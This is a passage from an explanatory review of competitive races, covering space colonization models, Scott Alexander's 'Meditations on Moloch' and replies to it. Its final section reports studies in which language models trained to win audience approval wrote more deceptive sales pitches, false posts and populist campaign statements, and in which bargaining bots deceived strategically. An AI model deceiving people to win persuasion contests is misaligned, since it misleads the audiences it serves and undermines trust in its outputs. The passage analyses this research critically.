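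A good mutation can also fail to spread through a population. According to *Selective sweep probabilities in spatially expanding populations* (2026), a colony of microbes growing in a dish usually spreads outward much faster than a better mutant can displace its neighbours, so the mutant gains ground only at the boundary and never takes over the whole colony. In Hanson's model, an improvement that arose behind the edge might likewise never catch up with it.

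### Colonists that can copy and plan

A colony in Hanson's model starts from a single seed, an even smaller founding group than a pair of beetles. But the laboratory rows were only one dish wide, while a wave in space would have a very broad front, on which healthy lineages could overtake a damaged one from the sides. Chance would therefore probably matter less in space than it did in the Petri dishes.

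How accurately colonies copy themselves also matters. The self-fertilizing plants are the nearest equivalent to colonies that copy themselves accurately, and they suggest that the fastest of the existing types would win fairly reliably. Fourteen types were enough variety for the fronts to change, but the experiment was too short to show what new mutations would do over the hundreds of generations in Hanson's race. *Ambrosia beetle invasions are structured by inbreeding, intraspecific hybridization, and bridgeheads* (2026) notes that expansion load is heavier and more random when organisms don't mix their genes. A lineage that only copies itself can't easily lose a bad mutation while keeping its good ones. Colonists could avoid this by checking every copy, as Bostrom suggested for uploads, but selection could then act only on the original variety.

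Hanson's equation describes the speed a frontier finally reaches, assuming that technology has stopped improving and selection has had time to settle behaviour at the edge. None of these studies can test that assumption, because they show only how a front changes early on. The toads' front was still accelerating after seven decades, and the beetles had at most ten generations.

Unlike toads, colonists could plan. They could copy a neighbour's better ship or repair a bad design, which would make their frontier faster and more uniform than a frontier of beetles. They could also foresee where the race was leading and try to agree to stop it. Animal studies have no bearing on whether such an agreement would hold.

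People, however, can do the planning that toads can't. Team Bufo has proposed stopping the invasion at a dry stretch of coast south of Broome, in Western Australia. Managers would shut toads out of the artificial watering points there and release Queensland toads just ahead of the front. The researchers expect the Queensland toads to outcompete the invading toads and breed with them, producing young too slow to cross the dry country in one wet season. They admit that heavy cyclone rains could defeat the plan. The plan is possible only because people can get ahead of the toads. Hanson thought no police force could get ahead of colonists already moving as fast as anyone can.

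## 2012 to 2018: How much a race across space would waste

Hanson's frontier colonists use up resources to stay ahead, but his 1998 model gives no estimate of how much of the reachable universe they would use up. It could be nearly everything, which would destroy most of what the future could hold, or less than a millionth, which would be a minor loss. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that most resources would survive, and that colonists who wanted to use them well could claim about as many as colonists who didn't.

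### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilizations that begin colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts, a name Carlsmith later applied more widely, care only about expanding as fast as possible, and produce little welfare, or even misery. If the Locusts were bound to capture almost everything, no one could do much about it. But if the two civilizations split the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the outcome would be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

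Shulman expects something close to an even split, because the Eudaimonians can wait. They can send out the same kind of probe at nearly the same speed until they reach the farthest galaxies, and only then start using resources for welfare. Until then, their probes need only an extra instruction about what to do at the end. A self-replicating probe must already carry an AI, star maps and a library of technology, perhaps many billions of gigabytes, so the instruction might add a billionth to the data. The data would be a small part of the probe's mass.

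Shulman guesses that the extra load might make the Eudaimonians a trillionth slower. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a gap far smaller than chance differences, such as the spacing of stars, would cause. In the worked example for Hanson's model, by contrast, a lineage that spent a fifth of its resources on art or comfort at every launch fell about 220 light-years behind over only 10,000 light-years.

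In an endless race, even a speed advantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive, since the faster side would surround the slower one and take everything beyond. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe could follow. Only galaxies within some billions of light-years are reachable, which limits the distance over which selection can favor the faster side.

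The same limit reduces the incentive to burn resources. Shulman describes colonists who dismantle whole solar systems to build many-stage rockets with a one in ten trillion chance of reaching the frontier. The Eudaimonians might at first do the same whenever the extra speed won them more territory than it used up. But as the universe filled, there would be less territory left to win, and nobody would have a reason to burn the last oases. About half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius, so a large share of all oases would be settled when little remained ahead of them.

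One early commenter agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share, but thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

Another objection was that the probes' goals might mutate on the way. Shulman answers that computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors. If each of three copies has a one in a million chance of getting a given bit wrong, a majority vote gets it wrong only about three times in a trillion. That deals with copying errors, but Bostrom worried that even a perfect copy can change as it learns, and a probe clever enough to rebuild a civilization in every galaxy will presumably learn.

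### One launch for every reachable galaxy

The number of stops between home and the farthest colony determines how many times a goal has to survive being passed on. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that two or three stops would be enough. They wanted to show how easily aliens could have reached our galaxy, and did so by working out how humanity could reach other galaxies.

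In their plan, robots take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors power the mining for the next ones, so the work accelerates and takes about 31 years. Fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns or lasers, then send probes directly to every reachable galaxy. Since the launchers supply the speed, each probe needs fuel only to slow down at the far end. It delivers a replicator, which they assume weighs 30 grams. They note that a one-gram acorn can build a large structure that makes more acorns. Their cautious upper limit for the replicator is 500 tons, from a 1980 probe design.

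| Rocket used for slowing down | Launch speed (fraction of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch energy as collecting time, 30-gram replicators | Same, 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.50 | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.80 | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The collecting times are calculated as if all the energy the swarm collects goes to the launch. Even 11,400 years of sunlight is only about two millionths of the energy the Sun has yet to emit.

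A journal reply, *Importance of being sufficiently realistic*, calls the scheme conjectural and raises engineering and scaling problems with so large a collector. But a swarm a thousandth as large could still power the launch in about 250 days instead of six hours. It would be a more serious problem if nobody could build the replicators or the rockets at all.

On arrival, each replicator builds its own swarm and launches probes at the stars of its galaxy, so that nearly every star gets a colony within two or three generations. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that so few generations would give Hanson's selection for wasteful colonists little chance to work. Suppose that one colony in a thousand permanently adopts Locust values in each generation, and that selection neither favors nor disfavors the change. Then 58% of lineages would have changed after the 860 generations in the first 10,000 light-years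 of the earlier example, compared with 0.3% after three generations.

Long jumps preserve the launchers' values, good or bad, but they don't prevent selection among the launchers. S. Jay Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) models a universe in which different species expand at different speeds, and finds that the fast strategies tend to dominate even if they arise rarely. One reason is that the volume a species covers grows with the cube of its speed, so a species spreading at 0.9 of light speed covers 27 times the volume of one spreading at 0.3 in the same time.

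Long jumps would also change how a frontier could be policed. A group could escape its rulers by heading for galaxies too remote for anyone to catch it. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that the rulers could prevent this only by getting there first and leaving "police probes" across most of the reachable universe. These probes would avoid the problem that defeated Hanson's police, who had to chase settlers who were already ahead. But only a group that already dominated its home system could count on sending probes first.

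### What a little more speed is worth

The 2013 plan was designed to show that such a launch is possible, not to win a race. At Bostrom's prompting, Sandberg addressed racing in *Space races* (2018), which considers how much a civilization with mature technology should spend on going faster.

A probe travelling at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)c² per unit of mass, where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At low speeds γ is close to 1, and it grows without limit as v approaches c. The table applies this formula to a journey of 10 million light-years, leaving out the time and fuel needed to slow down.

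| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Mass converted to energy per kg of probe | Travel time (years) | Saved compared with the row above (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 kg | 11,111,000 | |
| 0.99 | 6.1 kg | 10,101,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 0.999 | 21.4 kg | 10,010,000 | 91,000 |
| 0.9999 | 69.7 kg | 10,001,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.99999 | 223 kg | 10,000,100 | 900 |

Traveling at 0.999 of light speed instead of 0.99 takes about 3.5 times the energy and saves about 91,000 years. Each further nine added to the decimal multiplies the energy by a little over three and saves about a tenth as much time as the one before.

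A civilization with a fixed stock of matter faces a trade-off between the number of probes it launches and their speed. Sandberg shows that if it makes a fraction f of the matter into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, the probes travel at c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light. Using half the matter for probes gives 0.87 of light speed. Using a tenth gives 0.995, but only a fifth as many probes of the same mass.

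When two groups from the same place compete and can see each other's plans, the richer group wins, because it can send the same probes to the same targets a little faster. A poorer group might do better by concentrating on a few targets, launching in secret, or gathering resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival would need 361 years by flying straight there, but can arrive after 214 if it harvests nearby space first. To win, it has to harvest for more than 7 years but less than 40.

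Both groups now have a reason to consume whatever is near home, which looks like the start of Hanson's fire. But the region they need to consume grows slowly as γ rises, because its volume is proportional to γ − 1 and its radius to the cube root of γ − 1. The solar system can supply enough for a γ of 2. Even a γ of 100 million, at which the faint radiation that fills all space becomes a danger to the probe, requires a radius only 464 times as large. Sandberg concludes that the resources used for speed would be very small compared with the space that could be reached.

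He allows an exception for groups that have all reached the highest possible speed. Each group can then improve its chances only by sending more probes as "lottery tickets", which could consume any amount of resources. He also assumes that nobody can profitably seize a settled system, because its owners could destroy the resources first. He warns that if groups lose contact before they agree on good rules, early conflicts could still cause massive losses.

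### Diminishing returns or a reason to burn stars

People who accept the same physics have drawn opposite conclusions about how much a race would waste. In a recent online discussion under posts by Wei Dai, who had argued with Hanson about the frontier in 1998, one participant thought a tiny fraction of resources would be enough to launch an absurd number of probes at nearly the highest speed, so burning more wouldn't help. Dai replied with a passage written by a language model and said it matched Dai's own understanding. According to the passage, anyone who wants to beat a rival's probe has to launch a faster one, so colonists who don't coordinate must turn almost all the matter and energy around them into propulsion.

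Each side is right about a different situation. A civilization with no competitors that speeds up from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed uses 3.5 times the energy to reach about 2.8% more volume in a given time, and even light speed would add only 3.1%. But if a rival is heading for the same galaxy at 0.99, the extra energy wins the whole galaxy. The rival can speed up too, and then both have used more energy for the same result. This is a negative-sum race, and the amount wasted depends on when they stop speeding up.

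Dai accepted that at some point another nine is no longer a meaningful advantage, but thought colonists would go on to compete by sending more ships, including warships. To illustrate, Dai offered a model in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each spends some amount of what it owns, c_A or c_B, and A's final holdings are

(0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B).

The first term is what A has left of the old galaxy, and the second is its share of the new one. In equilibrium, both spend 0.25, divide the new galaxy equally, and end with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to spend nothing and share the new galaxy equally, each would have ended with 1.

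The result depends on how strongly spending affects the division. In Dai's formula, a player who doubles its spending doubles the ratio of its share to its rival's. If doubling the spending raised that ratio by only 7%, each player would spend 0.025, or a twentieth of what it owned. The participants who expect strongly diminishing returns are in effect saying that the real contest is closer to this second case, at least for speed. It's less clear that returns on warships would diminish as strongly.

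Another participant, who had looked into the question for some time, used to think Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy, but now put the chance at about 30%. This participant noted that Hanson's papers never estimate the fraction lost, and thought that neither side had a strong argument yet and that the subject deserved more work.

### Long hops or short ones

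The case for little waste rests partly on the assumption that probes making long hops would win. The blogger itaibn disputes this in *Relativistic Colonization*, objecting that the probes in the 2013 plan do nothing for most of their journey. A better probe would gather matter and copy itself on the way, without stopping. It would reach a galaxy as a fleet, ready to settle all of it at once. A lone probe would have to land, build and launch again, and might need 50,000 years to fill a galaxy the size of the Milky Way. The fleet could set out 10,000 years later and still take most of the stars.

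Itaibn thinks such probes would carry whole societies, which would keep improving their ships and competing to reach new matter first. They would use much of that matter as rocket fuel, and whatever they threw backwards would be harder for later arrivals to use. If so, most of the reachable universe might go to waste. This is close to Hanson's original picture, but at much higher speeds.

A commenter replied that a probe can use matter along its path only by accelerating it to the probe's own speed or by stopping to collect it, and both take a lot of energy. Detours can also cancel a gain in speed. A ship at 0.999 of light speed loses its advantage over one at 0.99 if its route is 0.9% longer, which happens if every leg points about eight degrees away from the destination. Itaibn answered that ships could stop rarely enough to average more than 0.9 of light speed, and that they would then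 compete to make as few stops as possible. But making fewer stops would bring the journey closer to the one Armstrong and Sandberg proposed.

Some stops are useful even without rivals. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. According to *Space races*, a probe launched at half the speed of light gets 86% farther if it stops every billion years to regain its speed. The gain is 60% at 0.8 of light speed and smaller for still faster probes. Stops a billion years apart would add few generations. But Dai suggested that direct flights might be practical only up to about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies. Colonies far from home would then always have new targets to compete for.

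### Dust, brakes and starlight

Dust largely determines how fast and how far a probe can go in one flight. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026) reports that about a centimetre of graphite or quartz should protect a spacecraft from all but the largest grains, which no shield could stop. A grain strikes with about 300 times as much energy at 99% of light speed as at 20%.

Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that probes would have no shields and relied on sending spares. The number needed for one to survive is exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A is the probe's frontal area and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. At 0.99 of light speed, they got 31 probes for the farthest galaxies and rounded it up to 40. Because the formula is exponential, ten times as much dust would raise the number from 31 to about 700 trillion. They admit that flights beyond our local group of galaxies would then be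 problematic.

Interstellar gas limits a probe's speed by heating it. *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026) finds that the gas barely slows a large probe near light speed, but that the probe absorbs tens of megawatts through its hull. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cubic probe would reach the melting point of iron at 0.997 of light speed, and that a metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre would reach it at 0.99995. A probe made of ordinary matter would therefore melt before reaching the speed in the last row of the speed table, and the bidding over speed would have to stop at that limit.

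Slowing a probe down may be harder than getting it up to speed. A rocket has to brake its remaining fuel as well as its payload, so the mass at launch grows exponentially as the exhaust gets slower. The fusion probe in the 2013 plan weighs about 15 tons at launch to deliver 30 grams. If its exhaust were half as fast, it would have to weigh about 6 million tons. *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass*, an answer on the forum LessWrong, argues that this sensitivity may determine whether space colonization is feasible at all. Another critic doubted that anyone could fit a fusion reactor and engine into 30 grams. Probes that could brake against the thin gas or magnetic fields of the target galaxy would avoid much of the problem.

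The possible waste also depends on how quickly colonists can use up a star. A race across the Milky Way at nearly light speed would take 100,000 years, and in that time a star like the Sun gives off only about a hundred-thousandth of its lifetime's light. Colonists who could only collect starlight could not use the rest during the race. If they could convert matter directly into energy, perhaps with small black holes as Dai suggests, they could burn whole stars before the race ended.

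These limits also affect how many generations the race would last. If dust or the difficulty of braking ruled out long flights, colonists would have to travel in short hops, and selection would again have time to change them. Crossing the Milky Way could take a single flight, or about 8,600 flights as long as those in the worked example for Hanson's model.

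## 2014: Scott Alexander's Moloch and the replies to it

Nobody has yet started the races that Shulman, Armstrong and Sandberg analysed. But Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, argued that similar races already shape firms, schools, laboratories and governments, and could lead to outcomes such as Hanson's ems and Bostrom's mindless outsourcers.

Alexander took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. By tradition, Moloch was the god to whom people burned their children in return for victory in war, and Ginsberg turned him into a monster made of factories, banks, armies and prisons. Alexander thinks capitalism, which many commentators take the monster to be, is a big part of it but not the whole. He reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps a system going if everyone hates it. In his view, nobody is in charge, and people respond to incentives that none of them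 chose. He thinks picturing the system as a person makes it easier to notice that no person is running it.

His opening example is an imaginary country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticizes one or fails to enforce one. All the citizens, including the leaders, may hate the rules, but each obeys for fear of the rest. They would be better off if they all stopped together, but no one can safely stop first.

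### Fish farms, rats and second jobs

Alexander then gives fourteen cases, most of them closer to real life. In one, a thousand companies each run a fish farm on the same lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. But the waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If n farms go without filters, those farms earn 1,000 − n dollars each and the others earn 700 − n.

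| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 |
| 1,000 | | $0 |

Whatever the others do, an owner who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to dirtier water. The owners face the same problem as the herders on Hardin's pasture, except that they try to solve it. All of them but Mike sign a pact to use filters. Mike then earns $999 while everyone else earns $699, so others start to leave the pact. Free riders earn more than they would under full cooperation as long as there are fewer than 300 of them.

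In another case, rats live on an island with so much food that they have time to make art. After a few generations there are ten thousand of them, the most the island can feed, and some of each new generation starve. A sect that gives up art to look for food loses slightly fewer of its members, and eventually no rat makes art. Rats who limit their families or ration the island's nuts also lose out to rats who don't.

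Families who compete for houses near good schools may be in a similar position. If one family takes a second job, it can outbid the others. Once every family has done so, each gets the house it would have had anyway but has less time at home.

Alexander calls such a situation a multipolar trap. In its general form, people compete for some goal, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others copy them or disappear. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but they have all lost the thing they sacrificed. The competitors can then sacrifice something else, and so on until they have nothing left to trade.

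In four of the fourteen cases, competition is too weak to ruin anyone but still prevents improvement. Scientists may agree that a stricter statistical method would be better, for example, but whoever adopts it alone will publish fewer striking results. One reader suggested a way to raise the standard gradually, without everyone having to change at once. A scientist can, with little sacrifice, praise colleagues who are a little stricter than average and criticize those who are laxer.

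The cases don't all fit the general form. One is an auction in which both of the top bidders have to pay, so people may end up paying $10 for a $1 bill. They lose money, but no way of life disappears. The fish farmers and the families are in negative-sum races. The island is partly a case of selection among values, because a rat that never cared about art has no reason to want a rule protecting art. Carlsmith later complained that the essay merges the two kinds of case.

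### What has held competition back

If nothing limited this process, people would have lost everything they could trade away long ago. Alexander gives four reasons why they haven't and expects technology to weaken all of them.

The first reason Alexander gives for why competition hasn't destroyed everything people value is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have more food than they need, until others arrive and multiply and the surplus runs out. Alexander thinks people now live in a similar time of plenty, which Hanson calls the "dreamtime", and so have resources to spare for music and philosophy.

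This plenty has lasted partly because of physical limits, such as how slowly people reproduce. Writers in the Quiverfull movement, whose members are Christians who try to have as many children as possible, have calculated that if they made up 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be about half the population after three generations. The exact figure is 57%, but only if all the children stay in the movement. The writers themselves say that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, each couple would have only 1.6 children who stayed, and after three generations the movement would have shrunk to less than 1% of the population. People who could copy themselves as adults wouldn't have to wait for children to grow up, and the copies might be less likely to leave.

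Physical limits also restrain cruelty. Starving or exhausted slaves produce less, so even an owner who cares only about profit has a reason to feed them and let them rest. Alexander cites a historian who thought that the whips and chains of the American South were probably inefficient, and that ancient owners often did better by paying slaves wages or letting them buy their freedom. A blogger who replied to the essay point by point in 2015 countered that most economic historians think Southern slavery was efficient. If so, this limit never gave people much protection. Technology could weaken it further, since drugs can replace some sleep, trackers can prevent escape, and robots don't need rest.

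The third restraint is that competitors often have to please people in order to win. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia may care only about profit, but American customers won't buy its coffee if it gets too bad, and its workers will leave if it treats them too badly. This restrains the plantation only while its profits depend on those customers and workers. It would have a reason to use a pesticide that raised the harvest but secretly made customers ill. It could cut wages if there were five applicants for every job, and it wouldn't need the workers if a robot could pick coffee more cheaply. Alexander thinks democracy has the same weakness, because politicians serve voters only as far as good policy wins elections.

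Alexander relies most on coordination as a restraint. Governments, guilds, religions and friendships all combine an agreement with some way of enforcing it. Even students can do this, by shunning classmates who cheat. The internet makes it easier to organize, but technology also improves propaganda and lets people trade in ways that no authority can trace or stop. Coordination also fails if the people who want a rule are weaker than those who would break it. Alexander expects everyone would be weaker than a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than all of humanity.

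He expects the loss to be total if these restraints fail, and writes that competition won't leave us "even one lousy galaxy". The models of space colonization don't support a claim that strong. Hanson's colonists leave a great deal unused behind the frontier, and Shulman's patient Eudaimonians end up with about half the universe. No colony of artistic rats could survive on the island because any hungry rat could walk in, but a colony in a star system that nobody can profitably attack has a better chance.

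### Land's position and the gardener

Nick Land, the philosopher whose idea of the Ascended Economy Alexander later took up, accepts much of this picture and thinks people should go along with it. As Alexander describes Land's position, societies that defy nature, for example by supporting people who couldn't survive on their own, tend to decline and fall. Land calls the power that punishes them "Gnon", a name based on the reversed initials of "Nature and Nature's God".

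Alexander agrees that a society can't ignore these pressures entirely, since it might then be too poor and unstable to last. A society that focused only on them might resemble Sparta. But he doubts that conforming to them would make a society much safer, because whatever made it successful so far did so regardless of its welfare, and may next lead something else to succeed.

He also accuses Land of missing the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. If that is true, the winners of a long competition could be far cleverer than people and care about nothing worthwhile. Alexander's example of something horrible that evolution produced is a wasp that lays its eggs in a living caterpillar, which the young then eat from the inside.

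Another blogger, Warg Franklin, proposed a compromise in which people would build a small, strictly ordered society with strong traditions, and control markets, war, evolution and the spread of ideas inside it. Alexander admires the diagnosis but thinks the society would fail to keep competition out. Outsiders would still compete with it through armies, trade and ideas, so it would have to compete too, lose, or spend more and more on its defences. Bostrom had made much the same argument about a single country, and both arguments would be weaker if defence were easy.

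Alexander therefore wants a gardener for the universe, a superintelligence that shares human values and permanently prevents anyone from competing with it. In Bostrom's terms, this gardener is a singleton. Alexander thinks it is possible because an AI that can design a better AI might improve so fast that it leaves every rival far behind. He thinks humanity would be doomed if several AIs did this at once.

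Before he reaches this remedy, Alexander considers monarchy. He suggests that a king has already won every competition and is therefore free to act for the good of the whole, although he may turn out to be a Stalin. Several readers objected that no king has won every competition. A king depends on generals and officials who could replace him, so he has to keep them happy even when that harms the country. Kings also have foreign rivals. The blogger who replied at length imagined a small monarchy next to a country with very low taxes. To attract business, the monarch might have to cut taxes too.

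A superintelligence might not need generals, and if it had no equal, it wouldn't have foreign rivals either. So the objection is stronger against kings than against the gardener. But the remedy then depends on a single AI getting far ahead, which Hanson had disputed in a long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The AI's designers would also have to give it the right values before it became too powerful to correct.

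### How often people escape

*Meditations on Moloch* describes many traps but few ways out of them. *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), the first post in Zvi Mowshowitz's series *Immoral Mazes*, summarizes the essay's fourteen cases as bad equilibria in which people can get caught. In this summary, the fish farmers fail because they can't punish those who don't cooperate. This diagnosis is narrower than blaming competition in general, and it suggests a narrower remedy, such as a way to punish those who don't cooperate.

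The blogger's reply proposes a contract that requires all thousand owners to run a filter. It takes effect only if every owner signs, and a court fines anyone who later breaks it. Mike can no longer gain by staying out, because without his signature there is no contract and he earns nothing. If he signs, he earns $700.

Mike could still refuse to sign unless the others paid him. If he demanded $100 from each, he would earn $100,600 a month and they would earn $600 each, which is still better than nothing. The total would be the same, but every other owner could try the same trick, and then they might never agree. The blogger would let the courts decide whether Mike had a right to pollute the lake.

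This solution doesn't refute Alexander, because it relies on a contract that a court can enforce. But it does show that the owners don't need a ruler to design their industry. The blogger, a libertarian, thinks many small institutions like this could do most of what Alexander wants the gardener to do.

The reply also argues that people are less selfish than the essay assumes, and that even slight concern for others can be enough. In the country of electric shocks, someone would eventually tell their family over dinner that the rules are absurd. Family members would be reluctant to kill one another, so they would know that they all agreed, and the idea could spread from household to household. Another reader doubted this, and the story seems to assume that nobody at the table is an informer. The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards ask whether Alexander's view of human nature ignores the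 work of Joseph Henrich and Robert Frank.

Some of the races also appear to be slower than the essay suggests. The blogger argues that if countries had to keep cutting taxes and regulations to attract business, the whole world would look like Hong Kong. The reply cites studies that found no such race in air pollution or environmental certification, although there is some evidence of one in labour law. Some countries have no army, and Canada and Mexico live safely beside a neighbour they couldn't defeat.

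Other readers complained that the essay leaves people unaware of how much economists already know about these problems. Economists have long studied free riding and pollution, and have proposed remedies such as taxing whoever causes the damage. Frank already had a name, "positional arms race", for contests in which everyone makes a sacrifice and nobody's rank changes. His examples include universities that bid against each other for whatever will raise their rankings.

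The blogger concludes that present-day traps are manageable and that the only two serious ones left are a world of competing ems and a superintelligence with bad goals, but the blogger doesn't try to solve either. Alexander's main prediction therefore goes largely unanswered, since he agrees that people have often escaped so far. Those escapes depend on courts, customers, workers and fellow feeling, and he argues that technology could make all of these matter less. The reply is a stronger objection to his suggestion that only a gardener could help, because institutions might improve too.

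### Whether winners must give up everything

In notes for a possible project on the essay, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute questioned whether competition has to destroy everything except the trait it rewards. The answer may depend on whether competitors can make up for a lack of one quality with more of another.

Suppose a political party has ten units of effort to divide between image and sensible policies. If each unit of image wins three votes and each unit of policy wins one, the party does best by spending everything on image, for 30 votes. But suppose voters insist on some of both, so that the party's votes are the two amounts multiplied together. Spending everything on image then wins nothing, while an even split wins 25, the most possible, so even a party that cares only about votes would put half its effort into sensible policies.

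The same notes suggest that better information can protect people. Journalists would be eager to report that a plantation's coffee was poisoning its customers, and technology makes such harms easier to discover. One reader replied that companies can also suppress information. American food producers had successfully lobbied for laws against filming how they treat animals, and British libel law can deter journalists from reporting that a product is harmful.

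The researcher also thought that a little coordination could make some of the nightmares turn out well. If engineers could build unconscious workers out of parts of emulated minds without destroying anyone, those workers would be no worse than today's machines, as long as people owned them and enjoyed what they produced. Bostrom's outsourcers are similar workers, but in their world nobody is left to enjoy anything. Which outcome occurs depends on whether the owners can keep their property.

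A participant objected that in an intense enough contest, any resources spent on goals other than winning make a competitor more likely to lose. The researcher agreed that the larger danger was a society being overrun by another that had optimized itself for conquest, or by expanding aliens. A party that needs sensible policies to win will keep them, but this won't protect what people value most if it doesn't help anyone win. But the researcher wondered whether a society efficient enough to conquer others would also have to be very good at cooperating.

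### Cooperation as a way of winning

A year after the essay, Alexander developed that idea in a fable, *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015). Links at the top of the fable lead to Hanson's blog and Land's, among others. In the story, the Goddess of Cancer orders every living thing to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. The Goddess of Everything Else shows them, without ever asking them to disobey, that they will multiply and conquer more successfully if they work together.

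Single cells join to form animals, which reach new islands and outnumber the cells that stayed in the swamp. Animals form packs and hives, and tribes form civilizations that grow rich through trade. At each stage the Goddess of Cancer first tempts members to cheat, as tumours and freeloaders do, and then sets the new groups against each other. But the groups survive, and war between them often rewards those that cooperate best. In the end people no longer want to kill and conquer, and they spread across the stars in peace.

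The fable is a useful correction to the rat example because it describes competition creating things worth having as well as destroying them. Its early stages have some basis in biology, since animals consist of cooperating cells, but the happy ending doesn't follow from them. Cells, wolves and tribes cooperate because it helps them win. The story gives no comparable reason why people who have lost the desire to multiply would do better than people who still have it, and Hanson's argument about evolved values suggests they would do worse.

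Even if competition always favours cooperation, the cooperators might not have lives that anyone today would want. The cells in an animal's body cooperate, but each does one job and dies when the body no longer needs it. The human equivalent might be Shulman's superorganisms or Bostrom's assemblies of modules.

### Language models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025) borrowed the name Moloch from Alexander for their paper *Moloch's Bargain*. They tested whether training a language model to win over an audience would also make it less honest, even though nobody asked for that.

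They used two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 different people, who gave their opinions and chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message and the reasoning that had led to it. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought.

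After training on 1,024 items per task, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new ones. GPT-4o, a stronger model, checked the messages for false or harmful content. These results are for the training version that included the audience's thoughts. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
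|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in the posts. El and Zou report that this happened even though they had told the models to remain truthful.

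The percentages in the paper's abstract make the effect look larger and neater than it is. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The run with the larger sales gain, 6.3%, had only a 5.7% rise in deception.

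Some of the differences may be due to chance. If Llama wrote one pitch for each test product, its deceptive pitches increased from about 23 to 27. On the same assumption, Qwen's false posts increased from about 17 to 49, which is very unlikely to be chance. Yet Llama's false posts became less common while its win rate rose, so winning doesn't always require more deception.

In the simpler version of the training, misleading sales pitches from Qwen became 57% more common, but its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a point. Perhaps the training itself made the pitches less accurate, whether or not that helped them win. One test would be to train a copy on randomly chosen messages and see whether its pitches also become more misleading.

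El and Zou also tested whether real people shared the simulated audience's preferences. People who compared pitches by the trained and untrained versions of Llama preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, close to the result in the simulation. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the false claims were the reason.

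Two papers report similar behaviour in related settings. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that models rewarded only for being persuasive can start to misbehave without being told to, and that suitable safeguards reduce the risk. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among language models bargaining with each other in simulations, and warns that the same could happen when companies train models to maximise profit.

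These experiments bear most directly on Alexander's coffee plantation example. An audience's approval is a good substitute for its interests only as long as the audience can't easily be fooled, and a process that selects for approval may find ways to win it without serving those interests. This happened in the experiments, and it didn't require any intent to deceive on the models' part.

A multipolar trap also requires that competitors who stay honest lose to those who don't. El and Zou's models competed against their own earlier versions for a single choice by each customer. No honest rival went out of business, no customer returned a watch case that turned out not to be silicone, and no regulator fined the seller. To test whether honest competitors lose, researchers would need a market that runs for many rounds, with customers who remember and honest firms that can go bankrupt. They could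 then add fines or public reviews to see how much enforcement honest firms need to survive.

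## 2019 to 2025: Whether good values can compete

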